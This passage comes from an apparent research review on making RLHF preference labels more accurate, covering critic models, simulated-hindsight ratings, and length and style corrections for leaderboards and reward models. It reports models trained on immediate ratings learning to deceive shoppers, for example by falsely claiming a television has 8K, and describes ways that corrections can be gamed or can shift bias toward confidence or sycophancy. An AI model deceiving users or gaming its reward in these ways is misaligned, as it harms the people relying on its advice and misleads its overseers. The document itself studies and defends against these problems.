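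Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, a larger difference than chance would readily explain. Because the researchers knew what was wrong with each summary, they could tell that the critiques made raters more accurate. The critiques added little time, but raters who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Critiques also introduced errors. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults that assisted raters reported to be valid, about the same as the 73% without assistance. But assisted raters reported more faults. The number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the published averages imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. For ordinary model-written summaries, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of that drop was presumably deserved, but the researchers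 couldn't say how much because nobody had planted flaws in those summaries.

Saunders and colleagues first tried critiques in a task where raters compared responses, but found that task harder to work with. Their results therefore apply most directly to finding faults in a single response. They also found signs that models may detect problems they don't mention in their critiques, so raters shouldn't assume that a response has no faults because the model didn't criticize it.

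McAleese and colleagues used a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one, which gave later raters a known answer. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed the programs, typically for about 50 minutes each. CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. In a test on errors that earlier raters had found, contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete reviews than those without. Their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of unaided contractors, but fewer than CriticGPT's own.

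Critiques that report more problems include more real bugs but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by choosing longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training labels. Finding out would have required collecting a separate round of data for each one.

They also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second rater who read its critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of critiques on ratings, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out as suspect. Some of the answers marked down may also have been fine,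 since the 24% counts changed ratings and not confirmed errors.

CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings of critiques, so it could have learned to write critiques that merely sound convincing. The inserted bugs partly guarded against this, because raters could check whether a critique had found the bug. Raters who had a description of the bug also agreed more about which critique was better. Their agreement is more reassuring than usual because they shared a correct answer and not just an impression.

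McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on labels from assisted raters. They warn that critic models may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones. Raters who overlook different things can correct one another, but if they all read the same false criticism, they may all accept it.

A later experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), shows how readily people follow a model's suggestions. In it, 410 people labelled themes, such as distrust of vaccines, in quotations from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

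Raters with suggestions weren't faster. In the main dataset, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for those without, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They felt more confident, and they followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the standard for judging language models, the models appeared to perform better.

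The themes were a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. It does show that a developer who gives raters a model's opinion can't then use their labels as an independent check on that model. For preference labels, developers could record each rater's vote before and after the rater reads a critique. They would then know which votes the critique changed and could check a sample of those.

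### Sources and experts

Raters can also check answers against sources. Wang and colleagues told raters to search the internet when they were unsure about an answer's correctness, but a rater who wrongly feels certain that Mercury has the shortest day has no reason to search. A stronger rule would require raters to quote the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim. Wu and colleagues came close to this by having workers mark the passages that contained missing information.

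For difficult subjects, developers can hire specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters to have relevant degrees for science and mathematics questions, and software engineering experience for code. Nvidia barred these raters from using language models, which ruled out the kind of help OpenAI tested. After filtering, agreement was almost identical among science specialists (a kappa of 0.894), code specialists (0.897) and raters of general questions (0.896). These figures can't show whether expertise helped, because the groups judged different questions and the filter had already removed most disagreement.

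Wu and Aji's comparison of experts with crowd workers is better evidence because it used known errors, but it didn't isolate the subtle mistakes that a developer would most want to pay an expert to find.

### Judging after the outcome

Sometimes a rater can't judge advice well because its value depends on what happens next. A shopper who has just heard that a television has every feature they want will rate the conversation highly, but may change their mind when the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters the consequences of the advice before they rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them.

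Let $z$ be what the user believes after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the value the user can expect in that state, given what they then decide to do. In simplified notation, the two ways of rating the conversation are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

The first averages over the user's own beliefs $b$, which the chatbot can influence. The second averages over the beliefs $P^W$ of a world model, which simulates outcomes without access to the conversation. With the second, the chatbot can still affect what the user does, but it can no longer raise its score by making the user too optimistic.

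Suppose a television lacks the 8K resolution that a user needs. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that the television has 8K, the user is 90% sure that it does and buys it. These numbers are invented.

| Chatbot's answer | User's action | Value the user expects | Value with an accurate world model | Value if the world model gives 8K a 20% chance |
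|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of 8K | Buys | 0.8 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Honest answer | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Immediate ratings reward the lie, while hindsight ratings reward honesty even when the world model's predictions are somewhat uncertain. If the world model assigned 8K a probability above 50%, hindsight ratings would reward the lie too. The method therefore depends on a world model that is right more often than not about the facts that matter.

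Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see a table of facts about three options, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. In the shopping task, training on hindsight feedback raised both simulated satisfaction and the true value to the customer, whereas training on immediate feedback steadily raised simulated satisfaction while true value fell below zero.

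The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about the products' features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. True value was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

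| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served participants better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true value. The researchers knew every product's features, so they could check the ratings against a known answer.

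The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers assigned participants their requirements. The hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so one or two odd cases are less likely to explain the result. The experiment shows that people judge differently once they know the outcome, and that simulated hindsight can train a more honest shopping assistant. But a language model supplied all the training feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy trained on human raters' hindsight labels would perform.

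Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because whether the purchase was a mistake depends on one fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. For legal advice or a scientific explanation, the world model would have to contain the facts that the rater couldn't check.

### The protocols compared

An asterisk marks an entry that rests on argument alone.

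| Protocol | Cause addressed | Best evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions with marked errors | Vague overall verdicts | Agreement: higher than for choices between responses | Six minutes per question, the same as comparing four responses | Tone and overall impression can still affect each mark |
| Written justifications* | Satisficing | Raters have to find something to say about both responses | A few sentences per vote | The stated reason may not be the real one |
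| Tie option* | Forced choices without a preference | Indifferent raters no longer need a tiebreaker | Fewer decisive votes | Raters may stop looking for small differences |
| "Cannot judge" option* | Guessing when an answer is hard to check | Raters who know they are guessing can abstain | Fewer labels on hard questions | Confident but mistaken raters still vote |
| Pairs matched for length or format | Liking for length or layout | Votes: matching halved the advantage of detail for one model, with less effect for two others | Rewriting or selecting responses | Other cues remain, and real preferences for detail go unrecorded |
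| Raters who didn't write the prompt* | Liking for one's own opinions | Independent raters may not share the user's false belief | Extra raters | Raters share common misconceptions and must guess the user's intent |
| Model-written critiques | Errors that are hard to find | Accuracy: raters found 45% of planted flaws, against 27% unaided | A capable critic, with little extra rating time | False criticisms, which several raters may accept together |
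| Required source lookup* | Lack of information | Raters have to compare the claim with evidence | Time for every claim | A search that is only optional doesn't reach raters who feel sure |
| Expert raters | Lack of knowledge | Accuracy: experts penalised known errors far more than crowd workers did | Higher pay and fewer available raters | Subtle errors remain largely untested |
| Verdict after a simulated outcome | Misplaced optimism about results | Accuracy: true value of 0.43, against −0.16, after training on a language model's feedback | A simulation for every interaction | The world model may be wrong, or the outcome too complex to simulate |

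## Can the mismatch be corrected after the labels are collected?

After raters have voted, developers can still edit the labels, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed votes against refusals. Developers can also estimate how much a cue contributed to the votes and subtract its effect, or train the reward model to give the cue less weight.

### Predicting the vote at equal length

Suppose a language model wins 62% of its comparisons, so its log-odds of winning are ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Its responses are usually longer than its rivals', and a regression attributes 0.30 of the log-odds to that difference. Subtracting this leaves 0.19, which gives an estimated win rate of about 55% if both responses were equally long.

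LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied this idea to its public ranking, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. Style control adds terms for the style of the two responses:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

Each $z_k$ measures how much the two responses differ in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and $\gamma_k$ is its fitted weight. LMSYS normalises each difference by dividing it by the sum of the two values, so the difference between 40 and 20 tokens counts for far more than the difference between 520 and 500.

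In the LMSYS regression with all four features, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text had weights of 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists in these votes was therefore associated with longer answers. With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

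Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, made a similar correction to an automatic benchmark. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The researchers fitted

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\big(\Delta\ell/s\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big),$$

where $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the difference in strength between model $m$ and baseline $b$, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is its standard deviation. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which affects some models more than others. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

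Before the length correction, one version of GPT-4 scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, it scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07). LMSYS later found that the Arena ranking also rewarded length. If the increase is real, it suggests that AlpacaEval had weighted length more heavily than human voters did, but not that length should have no weight.

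A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%, while the raw rate was 3.7%. Discouraging large length weights in the regression lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

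### Corrections inside the reward model

An adjusted win rate is enough for a ranking, but a policy trains on scores for individual responses, so developers have to correct the reward model itself. An early method split the score in two. In *ODIN* (2024), researchers from Nvidia and the University of Maryland gave a reward model two output layers, or heads, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). The sum of the two scores had to predict raters' choices, while an added loss pushed all the information about length into one head:

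$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r_L,\ell).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with response length $\ell$ within a batch of training examples. After training the reward model, the researchers discarded the length head and trained the policy on the quality score alone.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out votes fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The new model was still much more accurate when raters had preferred the longer response (82.4%) than when they had preferred the shorter one (45.4%), though the gap was smaller than the ordinary model's (86.8% and 39.3%). Longer responses may really have been better in many of these pairs. The loss also removes a correlation across all prompts together, and Fein and colleagues point out that such corrections may not carry over to choices between responses to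 the same prompt. When eight students compared policies whose answers were about equally long, they preferred those trained with the quality head to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, changed the training data instead. They wanted the reward model to ignore any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening, so they added pairs that included responses to other prompts and labelled those pairs by rule. A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie.

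Suppose the dataset also contains a question about boiling an egg. The short answer about Jupiter beats a long, tidy answer about eggs on the planet question. The Jupiter and Mercury answers tie on the egg question, although one is longer and more confident. A reward model that scores by length gets both pairs wrong.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model's choices wrote shorter responses than one trained on the ordinary model's (1,723 characters against 2,416). Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%, but its raw win rate was only about two points higher. The researchers also added the meaningless opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. In best-of-N selection, the new reward model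 picked responses with this opening less often than the ordinary one.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods like RRM, which weaken the influence of irrelevant features, from methods that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, mainly does the latter. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality, and rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one of them. For example, it could change the length of Jupiter's day in the correct answer, and the reward model would learn to prefer the original. Crome also includes pairs of responses to the wrong question, labelled as ties. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

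$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for three reward models that the researchers built on the same nine-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
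| Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Crome's advantage over RRM is almost entirely in safety and reasoning, where Gemini's rewrites could supply knowledge that the original labels lacked. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment using a weaker, open language model for the rewrites and still reached 85.2%, which they take as a sign that the method matters more than the rewriting model's knowledge. But this model had 27 billion parameters, three times as many as the reward model, so it may have supplied knowledge too.

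Some newer methods correct a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues compare the model's internal activations for long and short versions of correct answers. The average difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$, which they remove from the activation $h$ of each response before the model scores it:

$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p.$$

This method reduced both the older model's bias toward long answers and the newer models' bias against them, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also reduced the bias against hedged answers, but did not work well on sycophancy or on preferences for particular language models' writing styles. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to remove biases from reward models. Movva and colleagues used the same tool to find features in votes.

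### Developers have to name the cue

Style control at first adjusted only for length and three kinds of formatting. In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone, and the rankings changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Until then, a cheerful tone had still helped models in the "style-controlled" ranking. Like style control, the retraining that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried and the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed require developers to choose the feature in advance.

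RRM doesn't need a list of cues, but it covers only cues that don't depend on the prompt. Whether a response flatters the user depends on what the user said. Attached to another question, the same response is just off-topic, so the new pairs teach the reward model little about flattery. Crome doesn't need a list of surface cues either, but it needs a list of what counts as quality, and the language model that writes this list may leave something out.

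### Optimisation can move to another cue

When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their policy became more confident and less accurate. Confidence can rise even if the correction removes exactly the intended cue, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a long response and 1 for a confident one, and the starting policy's long responses are mostly hedged. At β = 1, the formula for ideal training gives these shares.

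| Response | Starting policy | Trained on original reward | Trained with length reward removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, confident | 10% | 32.7% | 14.6% |
| Long, hedged | 40% | 48.0% | 21.5% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 17.7% | 58.5% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| All confident responses | 50% | 50.3% | 73.1% |

The correction left the reward for confidence at 1 point. Under the original reward, confidence had stayed level only because the reward for length offset it by favouring long responses, which were usually hedged. A test of the corrected reward model would show that the reward for length was gone and the reward for confidence had not increased.

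Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If developers test a correction only on a fixed set of responses, no score can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another cue or makes the policy worse, even if the developers know the real quality of every response in the set. To tell these apart, they need to optimise a policy against the corrected reward model and measure several features of the policy's outputs, including those they didn't target. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

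### A cue can carry real quality

LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation may make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. In the 62% example, suppose 0.20 of the 0.30 attributed to length came from explanations that voters needed. A fair correction would then subtract only 0.10, giving a win rate of about 60%. The votes would look the same, so the regression would still subtract the full 0.30 and give 55%. LMSYS acknowledges this limit and proposes randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

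Tone raises the same difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes, responses with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that some users had asked for that tone, with prompts such as "Roast me". Adjusting for tone would then treat some successful instruction-following as mere style.

Corrections to reward models can also go too far, as with the newer models that penalise long correct answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its comparison models similarly penalised length on mathematical reasoning. Its method separates features relevant to quality from the rest during training, and its scores hardly varied with length.

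### Why correctness can't be recovered from uninformed votes

Suppose raters don't know which planet has the shortest day, and 80% choose the more confident answer whether it is right or wrong. If the confident answer is Mercury and the other is Jupiter, which is correct, the confident tone adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the log-odds of choosing Mercury. Subtracting that leaves log-odds of zero, a 50% chance for each answer. The correction removes the misleading preference for Mercury but doesn't produce a preference for Jupiter.

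In general, let $a$ be everything raters can perceive about two responses, $c$ which of them is correct, and $v$ the vote. If raters can't judge correctness, then

$$P(v\mid a,c)=P(v\mid a).$$

Two pairs of responses that look the same to raters will get the same distribution of votes, even if the first response is correct in one pair and the second is correct in the other. Any adjustment that uses only the votes and the features raters can see must then give the same result for both pairs, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

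Correction works better if some raters can check the answers. Suppose raters choose the confident answer 80% of the time when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.85, so tone contributes their average, about 1.12, and correctness adds or subtracts 0.27. If developers can estimate the effect of tone and remove it, what remains is the weak signal of correctness that was already in the votes, and the correct answer wins about 57% of the time, whether or not it is the confident one.

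A reward model can also use information that raters didn't have. It starts as a language model, which may have learned in earlier training that Jupiter has the shortest day. If raters could check the answers to other questions, training on those votes may lead the model to score correct answers higher, and it could then do so on this question too. After Fein and colleagues removed the direction for hedging from their reward models, the models scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the correct answer higher, and did the reverse on the other questions. The scores apparently contained information about correctness that the hedging bias had obscured. But a developer can't check that information against the uninformed votes, and needs a source, a test or someone who knows the answer.
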